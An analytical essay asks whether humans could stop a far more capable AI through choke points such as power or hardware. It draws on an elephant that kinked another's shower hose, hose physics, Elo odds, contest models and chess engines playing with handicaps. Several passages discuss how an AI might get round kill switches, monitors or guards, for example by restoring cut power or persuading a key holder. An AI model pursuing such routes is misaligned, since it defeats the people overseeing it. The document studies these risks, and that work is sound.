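# The water hose analogy: can a weaker agent stop a much smarter one?

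## The hose analogy and the argument behind it

The water hose analogy is an argument that a weak party can sometimes stop a far stronger one. Suppose a strong man is spraying someone with a garden hose. His target could never wrestle the hose from him, but anyone can stop the water by folding the hose a few metres behind him, and then his strength and aim make no difference. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), the analogy suggests that people might be able to stop a superintelligence, meaning an agent much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as long as it depends on a choke point. A choke point is something the agent's activity needs and another party can cut off. Electricity is the obvious candidate, and others are computing hardware and any permission the system must get from a person before it can act.

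The analogy has no traceable first author, and the four premises below are a reconstruction. Two 2025 papers discuss similar ideas. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, raises the question "why can't we just unplug it?" and answers that a system might spread like a computer virus, or that people might not notice a superintelligence had emerged. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* discusses checkpoints, moments when human choices can still prevent a catastrophe. These include a superintelligence's dependence on human resources and the decision to shut it down. The paper expresses doubt that people could still intervene effectively at these checkpoints once a superintelligence exists.

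Companies are already building kill switches for AI, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

### The four premises

Written out, the argument needs all of the following.

1. Dependence: the stronger party's activity runs through a channel and stops when the channel closes.
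2. Reach: the weaker party can get to the channel.
3. Constant cost: closing the channel does not get harder as the stronger party gets stronger.
4. No way round: the stronger party can neither prevent the cut nor replace the channel.

Any of the four premises can fail while the others hold. A sprayer who carries a water tank on his back does not depend on the hose. A hose behind a locked fence is out of reach, and one that is too thick will not fold. A sprayer who looks behind him can pull the hose away or fetch another. The argument therefore needs all four premises to hold for as long as the danger lasts, since a fold stops the water only while somebody keeps the hose folded.

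Dependence and reach are facts about the layout, and a careful person could check them before any water flows. Whether there is a way round depends on what the opponent thinks of. A gap in intelligence should hurt most here, because the weaker party has to anticipate someone who is better at finding moves. Constant cost looks like the most obviously true premise when we picture the hose, and it is the one a real hose can test.

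### What Anchali did to Mary's hose

An elephant has stopped a bigger rival's water by folding the hose. Lea Urban and five colleagues described her behaviour in *Current Biology* in November 2024, and Bernstein Network's *How elephants use water hoses for showering* (2024) summarises their study. Mary, an Asian elephant at the Berlin Zoo, showers herself with a hose that she holds in her trunk, and swings it like a lasso to reach her back. A younger female, Anchali, began to interfere. She pulled Mary's hose towards herself, lifted it, kinked it, took a new grip and squeezed the kink, which sometimes disrupted the flow of water.

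Anchali did this too often for it to be a fluke. Higgs (2024), in *Elephant Tool Use Might Extend To Sabotaging Your Mate's Shower*, quotes Michael Brecht, one of the senior authors, as saying that she went through the whole sequence more than 50 times. Smithsonian magazine's *These Elephants Can Use Hoses to Shower* (2024) reports that Anchali, who was 12 while Mary was 54, kinked the hose better and more often with practice. She then found another method, which the researchers call a trunkstand, in which she laid her trunk across the hose and lowered her weight onto it. Stepping on the hose would have been simpler, but the elephants almost never do that, probably because the keepers scold them for it, according to Scimex's *A Berlin Zoo elephant loves to use a hose to shower*, which carries the journal's press release.

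The researchers disagreed about Anchali's motive. They gave her two hoses, one leading to Mary and one leading elsewhere, expecting a saboteur to pick Mary's. In 10 trials, Anchali kinked whichever hose was closer, according to Defector's *The Shower Beef Between Elephant Mary And Elephant Anchali, Explained*. This is only weak evidence against sabotage, because nobody knows whether she could tell which hose fed Mary, and she had a reason to leave Mary's alone, since the keepers usually stop an elephant from taking another's hose. The trunkstand left Brecht "pretty convinced" that she meant to sabotage the shower. Some of his colleagues thought the evidence was too thin and that she may have been playing.

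For the analogy, Anchali's motive matters less than Mary's reaction. When the water stopped, Mary stopped showering, but Defector reports that she did not try to fix the problem and did not seem to understand what Anchali was doing. She was often aggressive towards the younger elephant around shower time, yet the kink stayed in the hose. Mary found no way around it because she never diagnosed the fault, and we should not assume that a superintelligence would fail to do so. The gap between the two animals was also modest, since both are Asian elephants and Anchali could put her whole weight on the hose. The case is decent evidence that a rival with no particular skill at showering can find and use a choke point, repeatedly and in more than one way, but it is no evidence about opponents who look for the kink.

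### How hard it is to hold a hose shut

Brecht also told Defector that it is quite difficult to disrupt the flow through these big hoses. A rough calculation shows why. Water under pressure pushes back against whatever squeezes the hose shut, so the force needed to hold it closed is about the pressure times the area of the cross-section:

F ≈ p × πd²/4

Here p is the water pressure and d is the diameter of the hose. A 13 mm garden hose has an area of about 1.33 square centimetres. At a pressure of 4 bar, or 400,000 newtons per square metre, the force is about 53 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. The table shows the same calculation for three larger hoses, using assumed pressures. The diameters of the zoo hoses are the ones Higgs gives for the three hoses the researchers offered to Mary, the thinnest of which was the size of a garden hose.

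| Hose | Diameter | Assumed pressure | Force to hold it shut | About the weight of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden hose, and Mary's thinnest | 13 mm | 4 bar | 53 newtons | 5 kg |
| Mary's usual hose | 24 mm | 4 bar | 180 newtons | 18 kg |
| Mary's thickest hose | 32 mm | 4 bar | 320 newtons | 33 kg |
| Fire hose | 65 mm | 10 bar | 3,300 newtons | 340 kg |

The estimate is crude because it ignores the stiffness of the hose wall and the way a sharp fold makes a hose easier to close. Squeezing a longer stretch of hose also takes more force. But an error of a factor of two would not change the comparison, because the fire hose needs more than sixty times the force. It is five times as wide as the garden hose, so its area is 25 times as large, and the assumed pressure is two and a half times as high.

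A 70 kg person standing on a hose presses down with about 690 newtons. By the same formula, that is enough to close a hose up to about 47 mm in diameter at 4 bar, or about 30 mm at 10 bar. The same person could not close a larger hose by standing on it. The analogy therefore has a threshold, which is easy to overlook because a garden hose is so far below it.

The formula includes the hose's pressure and diameter but not the strength or aim of the man holding it. A weightlifter with a garden hose is no harder to cut off than a child with one. The premise that stopping a stronger party takes no more effort therefore holds only if the stronger party doesn't also have a bigger hose. For AI, the question is whether more capable systems also run through channels that are harder to cut, and a system's intelligence alone does not settle this. It also matters where along the channel the weaker party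 acts. Closing the valve at the hydrant with a few turns of a wrench is easier than stopping a fire hose by standing on it. Which parts of a real AI system resemble the valve is an engineering question.

People who are strong enough to close the valve may still hesitate because they need the water too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* describes a superintelligence that has worked its way so deeply into power grids, financial networks and communications that shutting it down could disrupt society widely.

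### Two claims about thresholds

People who say that intelligence stops mattering "beyond a certain point" can mean either of two claims, and the claims pull in opposite directions.

One claim is that beyond some capability gap, the weaker side can no longer resist. The capability gap is how much better one agent is than another at the tasks that decide a contest between them. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) puts the claim most bluntly, saying that less intelligent agents "can't permanently control more intelligent agents". Joe Carlsmith's *Option control* describes a more specific version, the "need SI-agent to stop SI-agent" hypothesis. It holds that only a second superintelligent agent can keep the first from having a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power over all rivals combined to take control of the world. Carlsmith uses "option control" to mean limiting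 what an AI system can do, as opposed to what it wants to do. He considers the hypothesis the strongest route to the view that option control is unrealistic against a superintelligence. Folding the hose is a nearly pure case of option control, because it limits what the sprayer can do without changing what the sprayer wants.

The other claim, saturation, is that more intelligence brings no better result beyond some level of skill, which one can call the task ceiling. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, scores intelligence within a given field from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level above which "further increases do not materially change performance". Spraying with a dry hose has a task ceiling of zero, because better aim won't get anyone wet.

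Neither claim is about how intelligent a system can become, though people confuse that question with both. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines ceilings on intelligence. Some come from the nature of intelligence, since even an optimal reasoner "would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Others come from the available resources (our solar system has one star) or the type of algorithm, and growth could level off at one of these well before it reached the limits of intelligence itself. Such a ceiling would limit the capability gap, but we still wouldn't know whether that limit lies below the point where resistance ends. The forum post *The Power of Intelligence* comes closer to the saturation claim, because it questions the common assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. It defines superintelligence as arbitrarily high cognitive ability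 within the laws of physics, so any limit on such an agent also applies to every less capable one.

Games show how far the point where resistance ends can be from the point where skill saturates. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can play perfectly, so even the most intelligent opponent can't do better than a draw. Skill saturates early, and the child's resistance never ends. In chess, a beginner's resistance ends long before skill saturates, since the beginner loses practically every game to a good club player, who would lose badly to the best engines.

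A task ceiling therefore helps the weaker side only if the stronger side's advantage levels off before the weaker side's chance of success falls to zero. In that case, the weaker side keeps some chance against every possible opponent. How that chance falls as the gap between the two sides widens is partly an empirical question.

The hose argument assumes that extra intelligence soon stops helping at the channel. A critic can accept this and still reject the conclusion by arguing that the contest is over who gets to the channel. That contest involves noticing the plan, guarding the hose, talking the other person out of it, or laying a spare line beforehand, and it would be surprising if extra intelligence soon stopped helping with those tasks.

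### Intelligence, power and control

Some of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Luuk defines it narrowly to separate it from knowledge. If two systems have the same accessible knowledge and computing budget, and each proposes a ranked list of hypotheses, the more intelligent system is the one whose hypotheses pass the test more often on average, with higher-ranked hypotheses counting at least as much as lower-ranked ones. Knowledge here includes whatever a system can read with its initial access, but not what it would have to discover by experiment or obtain by hacking.

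Control, for Luuk, is the set of actions that an agent can carry out with the permissions, tools and physical access it has. Intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) together produce competence, his word for real-world impact and the nearest thing in his scheme to what others call power. He writes it as

IKC + KC + C

The first term is intelligence working through knowledge and control, the second is know-how that needs no great intelligence, and the last is the effect of authority or access alone. C appears in every term, so if C is zero, the whole sum is zero, however large the value of I. This is the hose argument written as algebra. The algebra is not evidence for the argument, though, because Luuk chose the form so that impact would vanish without control. He presents it as an accounting device, not a measured law. Also, folding one hose sets C to zero only if the agent has no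 other way to act.

Capability is the looser everyday term for how well an agent performs a task, through any mix of intelligence, knowledge and access. There are several ways to measure a capability gap. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the expected score between them. Luuk uses an intelligence multiplier, which is how many times faster the more intelligent agent reaches the same result.

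"Control" has a second meaning, and it is the one people usually have in mind when they worry about losing it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length rarely say what control is. Their own definition is the ability to "set and get" goals. The goals must be plausibly attainable, the agent must achieve them reliably, and they must not be a foregone conclusion. (Nobody is in control of the sunrise, however reliably it happens.)

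They list four things that control requires. An agent has to be able to set and revise goals. It needs a working control loop, in which it repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. The goals of its parts have to be compatible with the goals of the whole. It also needs what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety, a range of responses wide enough to deal with whatever happens in its environment. A thermostat lacks requisite variety if its heater is too weak for a blizzard, or if its heater is powerful but it measures the temperature only once a year.

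This fits the hose fairly well, since the person getting wet has to notice the spray, work out where the hose runs, and get there. Anchali had the grip to close a hose but may not have known which one was Mary's, in which case the fault was in her decision rather than her strength. Requisite variety is a more demanding version of the "no way round" premise, because the other side needs an answer to each countermove open to the sprayer. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. Only the second counts towards control, so a person who could fold the hose but never does is not in control.

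Their definition also separates stopping a system from being in control. Suppose a town lets an AI system run its waterworks but keeps an off switch. The town can stop the system at any time, but if nobody remembers how to run the pumps by hand, it will then have no water. For Chin and colleagues, control is always relative to who has it and at what level, and people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. The literature they survey mostly uses "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean that people fail to constrain the AI system itself. The hose argument needs this narrower sense, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Even in this sense, a successful fold only stops the man with the hose, since it doesn't improve his intentions and he will still be there when the folder's hands get tired.

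## How the chance of resisting changes with the capability gap

As the capability gap grows, the weaker side's chance of success may decline smoothly. It may instead stay fairly high and then drop suddenly. The claim that resistance ends beyond some gap requires this sudden drop. Or the chance may level off because additional skill no longer helps the stronger side.

With a hose, the chance of resisting drops suddenly, because at a given pressure a person's weight can close a hose only up to a certain width. Contests of skill usually involve more luck, and in the best-known formula for them, the weaker side's chance of winning falls smoothly as the skill gap grows.

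### Chess ratings and the smooth decline

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the rating system that chess federations use. It predicts a player's expected score, where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, so it is negative for the weaker player. At a gap of 400 points, the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. It is about 24% at a gap of 200 and about 1% at 800. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten, so the expected score soon becomes very small but never reaches zero.

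An expected score differs from the chance of winning because it counts a draw as half a win. A score of 9% could mean 9 wins and 91 losses in 100 games, or 18 draws and 82 losses. If a defender only has to avoid losing, draws are successes too, so the chance of a successful defence can be up to twice the expected score.

The formula is least reliable at very large gaps, which are the ones that matter for the argument about superintelligence. Elo originally assumed that a player's performance follows a bell curve, which gives slightly different predictions.

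| Rating gap | Weaker side's expected score, by the formula above | By Elo's bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24% | 24% |
| 400 | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 800 | 0.99% | 0.23% |
| 1,200 | 0.10% | 0.001% |

The two versions agree almost exactly at 200 points and differ about ninetyfold at 1,200. Later tests on chess results found that weaker players win more often than the bell curve implies. But ratings come only from results, and there are no results for people against a superintelligence, so nobody can say how many points would separate them or what their curve would look like at so large a gap. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones, using existing systems, and found that oversight succeeds less often as the gap grows.

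### Why a smooth curve can look like a threshold

Suppose a town insists on a 99% chance of being able to switch off the AI system that runs its waterworks. On the Elo curve, that requires a rating advantage of 800 points, and 99.9% requires 1,200. A town 700 points ahead would miss the 99% standard, while a town 200 points behind would still succeed about one time in four. The rating gap at which a town falls short depends on the standard it sets. Two people can therefore agree on the whole curve and still disagree about whether the weaker side has "lost control", if one requires reliable control and the other only some chance of success.

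The curve also gets steeper when luck matters less. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two rival states that are competing to build a superintelligence. In their preprint, the chance that the leading state wins is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the capability gap and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. This is the Elo formula in other units, since Elo's version amounts to setting σ at about 174 rating points. At a gap of 0.5, the state that is behind has a 7.6% chance if σ is 0.2, but only 0.7% if σ is 0.1. As σ approaches zero, the smallest lead makes victory certain and the smooth curve turns into a step. The step is at a gap of zero, so in a contest without any luck the weaker side has lost as soon as it is weaker at all. Their model is about states, and only the shape of the curve carries over to people resisting an AI system. In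 that contest, σ would stand for accidents and for whatever the two sides don't know about each other.

Luck matters less in long contests than in short ones. A player who wins 52% of single rounds, a lead of 14 Elo points, wins the majority of 101 rounds about 66% of the time. This rises to 90% over 1,001 rounds, and over 10,001 rounds the player almost always wins the majority. An attempt to pull a plug is close to a single round, but a years-long rivalry in business and research is closer to 10,001 rounds, so a small advantage could decide it.

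The online essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* bases its argument for a threshold on small, consistent advantages. Its example is the video game Dota 2, where ratings run from 0 to about 14,000 and an average player has 2,000 to 2,500. The essay estimates that every 1,500 points a player gains triple his team's odds of winning. Going from 2,000 to 14,000 therefore multiplies the odds by 3^8, or 6,561. The essay adds that strong players get rid of the weaknesses an opponent could exploit, so beyond some rating an average team would never win.

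The multiplication is valid if the estimate is right, but it still gives the average team one win in about 6,562 games. The claim that the team would "never" win needs separate evidence, and the essay offers only the example of a drunk grandmaster who beats ten people at once without seeing the boards. Ten games are too few to show whether an opponent's chance of winning is one in several thousand or zero, though the difference would matter little to a team that can play only once.

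### When the drop is real

Economists use contest success functions, which give each side's chance of winning from the resources it commits. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two families of them. In one, the chance depends on the ratio of the two sides' resources:

C₁^m/(C₁^m + C₂^m)

In the other, it depends on the difference between them, as in the Elo formula:

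1/(1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

C₁ and C₂ are the resources of the two sides, and m and k set how much a resource advantage counts. If the weaker side has 10 units and the stronger side has 100, the ratio form gives the weaker side a 9% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 0.1% chance when m is 3. The difference form gives it a 14% chance when k is 0.02 and a 2.7% chance when k is 0.04. If m is extremely large, the larger force always wins, as Lanchester's equations, a standard model of military combat, assume.

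The two forms differ most when one side has nothing. That side loses everything under the ratio form but keeps some chance under the difference form (12% in the example with k at 0.02). Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to fit an open battlefield where everyone is fully informed. The difference form suits conflicts with places to hide, poor information, and a victor who gets tired or distracted. A superintelligence wouldn't get tired, though it might well lack information. Hwang notes in a Santa Fe Institute working paper that there is no consensus on which form is more plausible, even though switching between them can drastically change a model's predictions.

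Resistance can also stop suddenly even when the chance of winning changes smoothly, because the weaker side gives up. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The other side's best reply is to match the keener side's spending up to a critical level, and to spend nothing beyond that. The keener side ends up spending about 66, and the other side spends nothing and accepts the 6.7% chance of winning that the difference form still gives it. The two sides differ in how much they value the prize, but Hirshleifer also mentions differences in how effective or costly their efforts are. People who guard an AI system might therefore stop guarding it long before their efforts become useless.

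A drop can be real for another reason, which is that each loss makes the next one more likely. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, describes a population of AI systems in which some leave people a share of the resources and others keep everything. Those that keep everything grow faster unless monitors catch and penalise them. If the monitors come from the same population, they get less reliable as the greedy systems spread. The tipping point is the greedy systems' share of the population at which the penalty no longer holds them back:

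tipping point = 1 − x/(rq)

Here x is the share the generous systems leave to people, r is the fraction of resources a caught system loses, and q is the chance of catching a system when all the monitors are reliable. If x is 20%, r is 50% and q is 80%, the tipping point is 50%. Below that the greedy systems die out, and above it they take over.

Mohseni's main result is that the threshold depends on how independent an AI system is of people, not on how capable it is. In his bargaining model, an AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only in return for what they contribute. If it could produce a fraction θ of its full output without them, it will give up at most 1 − θ of the resources. People need some minimum share to be as well off as they were before AI. If AI has made resources four times as productive in human hands, that share is a quarter. A deal that keeps people above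 the old level is then possible only while θ is below 75% (or lower still, if keeping their labour and institutions going takes more than a quarter). Greater capability doesn't change the threshold because it increases what the AI gets by cooperating and what it gets alone in the same proportion.

Capability matters again when people rely on threats, because their leverage depends partly on the fraction of the AI's potential output they could destroy. A fully independent AI would let people keep their quarter of the output only if they could destroy more than a quarter of what it could produce. Damage equal to half the AI's output today would equal only 5% of its output once it can produce ten times as much.

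The model measures whether people end up better or worse off than before AI, not whether they can stop a system. Mohseni also assumes, without showing it, that independence rises with capability. Still, the result gives the hose argument limited support, since it means that an AI can become much more capable without crossing the line, provided it still needs people. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the compatible point that whether an AI system's attempt to gain power succeeds depends on both its absolute capability and the constraints and opposition it meets. If so, resistance doesn't end at one fixed capability gap, because better defences would move the threshold.

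### Repeated attempts

Even a defender who stops 99% of attempts has only about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of stopping all of 100 independent attempts. The chance of at least one breach reaches 50% after 69 attempts.

| Chance of holding each time | Over 10 attempts | Over 100 attempts | Over 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
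| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To have a 90% chance of resisting all of 100 attempts, the defender needs to resist each one with a probability of about 99.9%. On the Elo curve, that requires a lead of roughly 1,200 points, compared with 800 for a 99% chance of resisting a single attempt.

The figures in the table depend heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose the 99% instead reflects doubt about a fixed fact, such as whether a valve closes completely. If the valve closes completely once, it will do so every time, so the chance of resisting all 100 attempts is still 99%. A defence that relies on physical layout is more like this than one that relies on a guard's alertness. But if the opponent learns from each failure, later attempts are more likely to succeed than early ones, and the table overstates the chance of resisting.

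Repetition also gives some support to Yampolskiy's claim that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. If every attempt carries the same chance of a breach, however small, and the attempts never end, a breach is certain eventually. But if a defender starts with a 1% risk and halves it after each attempt, the total risk stays below 2% over any number of attempts. It's hard to know whether anyone could keep halving the risk against an opponent that is also improving.

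The same arithmetic can help the weaker side when it can keep trying. An attempt with a 1% chance of success, made 100 times independently, succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. So it matters which side needs only one success. If cutting the power once would end the danger for good, people can fail many times and still succeed, as long as a failed attempt doesn't give the plan away. If they have to keep the power off while the system looks for ways to restore it, the system is the side that needs only one success.

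### Task ceilings

All of this assumes that a more intelligent opponent plays better. In tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses), that stops being true at a low level of skill, because a careful child can always draw. The board has nine squares, which can be filled in at most 362,880 different orders. The child completes a line when she can, blocks her opponent's lines, and avoids positions in which the opponent threatens two lines at once. Her expected score therefore never falls below 50%. Two players who always draw with each other have the same Elo rating, so the more intelligent opponent would be rated no higher than the child.

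Randomness can also produce a plateau. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses by rolling a fair die has an expected score of 50% against anyone, because there is no pattern to discover. A guard who rolls a die to decide which of two gates to check gets some of the same protection, because even the smartest intruder can only guess which gate he will check, unless the intruder can see the die.

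But a task ceiling doesn't always leave the weaker side with a chance. Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, also has a ceiling on skill. The player who moves first can force a win, so anyone who moves second against a perfect opponent loses every game.

### How much room there is above human skill

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* calls the distance between human performance and the best possible performance "headroom", and argues that some tasks have little of it. Tic-tac-toe and the Rubik's cube have little because people can already do them about as well as possible. Forks also have little. A machine might improve their design more than twice as fast as human designers do, but it couldn't make a fork twice as good, because forks are already about 95% as good as they can be.

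Other tasks have little headroom because they are too hard for anyone. The main example is predicting chaotic systems, where a small error in the starting measurements grows exponentially until it makes the forecast useless. Weather forecasts become no better than the historical average after about ten days. If the error doubled every two days, for example, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days, and measurements a million times as precise would extend it by about 40 days. Intelligence alone wouldn't provide those measurements. AI Impacts therefore expects that AI probably couldn't predict the weather much further ahead than people can. If human behaviour is unpredictable in a similar way, long schemes that depend on what particular people will do would also tend to fail.

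But an agent can often control what it can't predict. A good pinball player keeps the ball within reach of her flippers by repeatedly correcting its course, without calculating where it will be in a minute. People live with unpredictable weather by building roofs. Chaos would hinder a superintelligence much less if it could watch events and keep correcting its plans than if it had to settle its whole plan in advance. The limit on prediction therefore helps the weaker side most when the stronger side gets few chances to look and adjust.

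AI Impacts also lists competitive tasks among those that probably have a lot of headroom. In a competition, further improvement stays useful for as long as the opponent keeps competing. This counts against the hose argument, because keeping control of a switch against an opponent who wants it is a competitive task. Overall, AI Impacts guesses that the domains that matter have a lot of headroom, "but it isn't obvious".

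People who expect a distant ceiling reply that the physical world allows far more actions than a board game. Tic-tac-toe has nine possible first moves and chess has twenty, but nobody could list everything that someone with a laptop and a bank account could do. They also argue that, on an evolutionary timescale, humans built civilisations almost as soon as they were intelligent enough to, which suggests that human intelligence is near the minimum needed. It would be a strange coincidence if the maximum were only slightly higher.

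This reply seems right about the world as a whole but weaker for any particular contest. The number of possible actions doesn't determine how much skill helps, because many of those actions lead to the same result. A person locked in a concrete cell can move his arms in countless ways, but almost none of them opens the door. Luck and missing information also limit what the best choice can achieve in a single attempt. Carlsmith also points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that there is a wide range between "better than human" and "arbitrarily capable". An AI system could be far below the highest possible capability and still far above humans, or it could be only somewhat better than they are.

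The most direct way to test whether the ceiling is near or distant would be to keep the defenders and their equipment the same and test them against increasingly capable AI systems. If the defenders' success rate levelled off well above zero, extra capability would have stopped helping at that task. If it kept falling, especially if the newer systems won with moves the defenders' experts had never considered, the ceiling would still be some way off. AI Impacts describes how the wider economy would look if there were little headroom: much better advertisements would soon meet much better resistance, and brilliant virtual prosecutors would face equally brilliant virtual defence lawyers. Science would speed up briefly, then stay fast only where thinking had been the bottleneck.

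A plateau in such a test could still be misleading. If the test allows only three ways to act, the AI systems' results will level off once they have mastered all three, but a real opponent might have a fourth. The results would also be little evidence about other defences. For example, AI systems that had stopped getting better at picking a certain lock could still get better at persuading the person who has the key.

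## Evidence from unequal contests: chess handicaps, conquest and animals

Chess players have long used a handicap called giving odds, which can measure how large an advantage in pieces makes up for a gap in skill. A much better player starts with a piece missing, and if the game is then even, that piece is worth as much as the gap. In the comparison with AI, the weaker player's extra piece stands for whatever people have more of than the AI system, such as money, soldiers or power stations.

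### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tried this against Stockfish 14, a free chess program with an estimated Elo rating of 3,549. The best human player, Magnus Carlsen, is rated about 2,850, and titotal about 1,100, based on a rough conversion from online ratings. With equal pieces, titotal would be expected to win about one in 1.3 million games under the Elo formula.

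| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results | Approximate win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 games, 1 loss | 90% |
| Two bishops | 2 wins, 2 losses | 50% |
| Rook | about 20 games before the first draw, then about 30 more before the first win | 2% |
| Knight | lost every one of a few games | 0% |

The winning method was to avoid blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. Each side normally starts with 39 points, using the usual count in which a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9. Stockfish has 30 without its queen, so titotal begins 30% ahead. Once both sides have traded off all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, and the nine-point lead has grown to 50%. Trading also leaves Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with.

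Rook odds were much harder because a rook starts in the corner and is mostly useful late in the game. In the opening, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and had usually lost most of the lead by the time the rook came out. An advantage that takes a long time to use is worth less than its size suggests, and the same would be true of a kill switch that needs approval from three committees.

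The samples are small, so nine wins in ten games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 55% to over 99%, and we can infer very little from two wins in four. Even so, an extra queen clearly turned a hopeless contest into an easy one. titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity's position to that of an amateur facing a grandmaster, implying that the details of the fight hardly matter. titotal replied that there is always some imbalance of resources too large for intelligence to overcome.

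### Engines trained to play a piece down

Many readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of the essay, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, several pointed out that Stockfish chooses the moves that work best against perfect replies. One expected a human grandmaster playing "down a queen" to beat titotal "most times" by setting traps.

Later results support the objectors. Leela Chess Zero is a free program that learned chess by playing against itself. The ordinary version, playing without a knight, lost 7–3 to the grandmaster David Navara in March 2024, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. Volunteers then trained new networks on knight-odds games against a program that imitates strong human players. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, reports that the new version won 14 games, drew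 2 and lost 2 against another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman.

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, has published many of the scores since then. His *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) covers three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest speed-chess players in the world. The larger field tests are in *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026). In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

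| Leela plays without | Human side | Human's time | Score, human first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 3–15 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | rapid and blitz | 4.5–9.5 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, rated 2,473 | 60 min + 30 s | 4.5–3.5 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | blitz | 2–14 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 4.5–9.5 |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166 | 90 min + 30 s | 9–22 |
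| Queen (the human gives up a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, over 2,700 at blitz | 3 min + 1 s | 20–14 |

Xiong was the only player with a winning score in the queen-for-knight challenge. Grandmasters and international masters (the title below grandmaster) played more than 400 games at that time limit, and the next best result was a 25–32 loss. In Jerusalem, nobody won a game at rook odds with an accuracy below 97% (as measured by the chess site Lichess), and some players lost with 90% to 92%.

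The commenters' strongest point is that titotal's own result depended on the opponent. One of them puts the queen-odds version of Leela at between 2,000 and 2,900 on Lichess, depending on the time limit, while the higher of titotal's Lichess ratings is 1,600. Even if Leela's rating were only 2,000, the Elo formula would give titotal an expected score of about 9%, compared with about 90% against Stockfish. The handicap and the human are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from using an engine designed to play without its queen. A test of human defences could overstate their strength just as badly if it used an AI system that nobody had trained to beat them.

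### Why expecting perfect replies hurts

A chess program like Leela searches a tree of possible moves. As the search continues, it focuses increasingly on the replies that turn out best for the opponent. This is sensible in an even game, but when the program is a queen down, every line loses against best play, so the search can no longer distinguish moves that set a clever trap from moves that simply lose.

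Suppose one move sets a trap. 70% of opponents would choose the natural reply at first glance, after which the program wins 80% of the time. The other 30% would find the right reply, after which it wins 5% of the time. A quiet alternative wins 10% of the time whatever the opponent does. Against these opponents, the trap wins about 58% of the time (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 5%). But an ordinary search finds the right reply and assumes the opponent will too, so it values the trap at 5% and plays the quiet move.

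*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes the remedy the Leela programs adopted in 2025. After examining a position a set number of times, the program freezes its estimate of how the opponent will reply but keeps searching its own moves more deeply. The modelled opponent stays fallible, so the trap keeps its value. Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with the frozen estimate |
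|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The ordinary program played worse when it searched more, because the extra search made its predictions less like the moves its opponent actually played. Added intelligence failed to help here, but that offers the weaker side little reassurance, since a better model of the opponent removed the limit. Any AI system trained on human writing starts with a fairly good model of human mistakes.

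The programs also avoid even trades, the opposite of titotal's method, because, as Kaufman puts it, being down 9 to 8 is better than being down 5 to 4.

### What a piece is worth

The results show roughly how much extra material makes up for a gap in skill. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2,600 would break even at knight odds, and one rated about 2,400 at rook odds. VnExpress puts the full-strength program's rating above 3,600. On those figures, a knight makes up for about 1,000 points and a rook for about 1,200. These numbers are rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly against each other and the odds versions play quickly, but they show that one piece can offset a gap at which the weaker side would otherwise score well under 1%.

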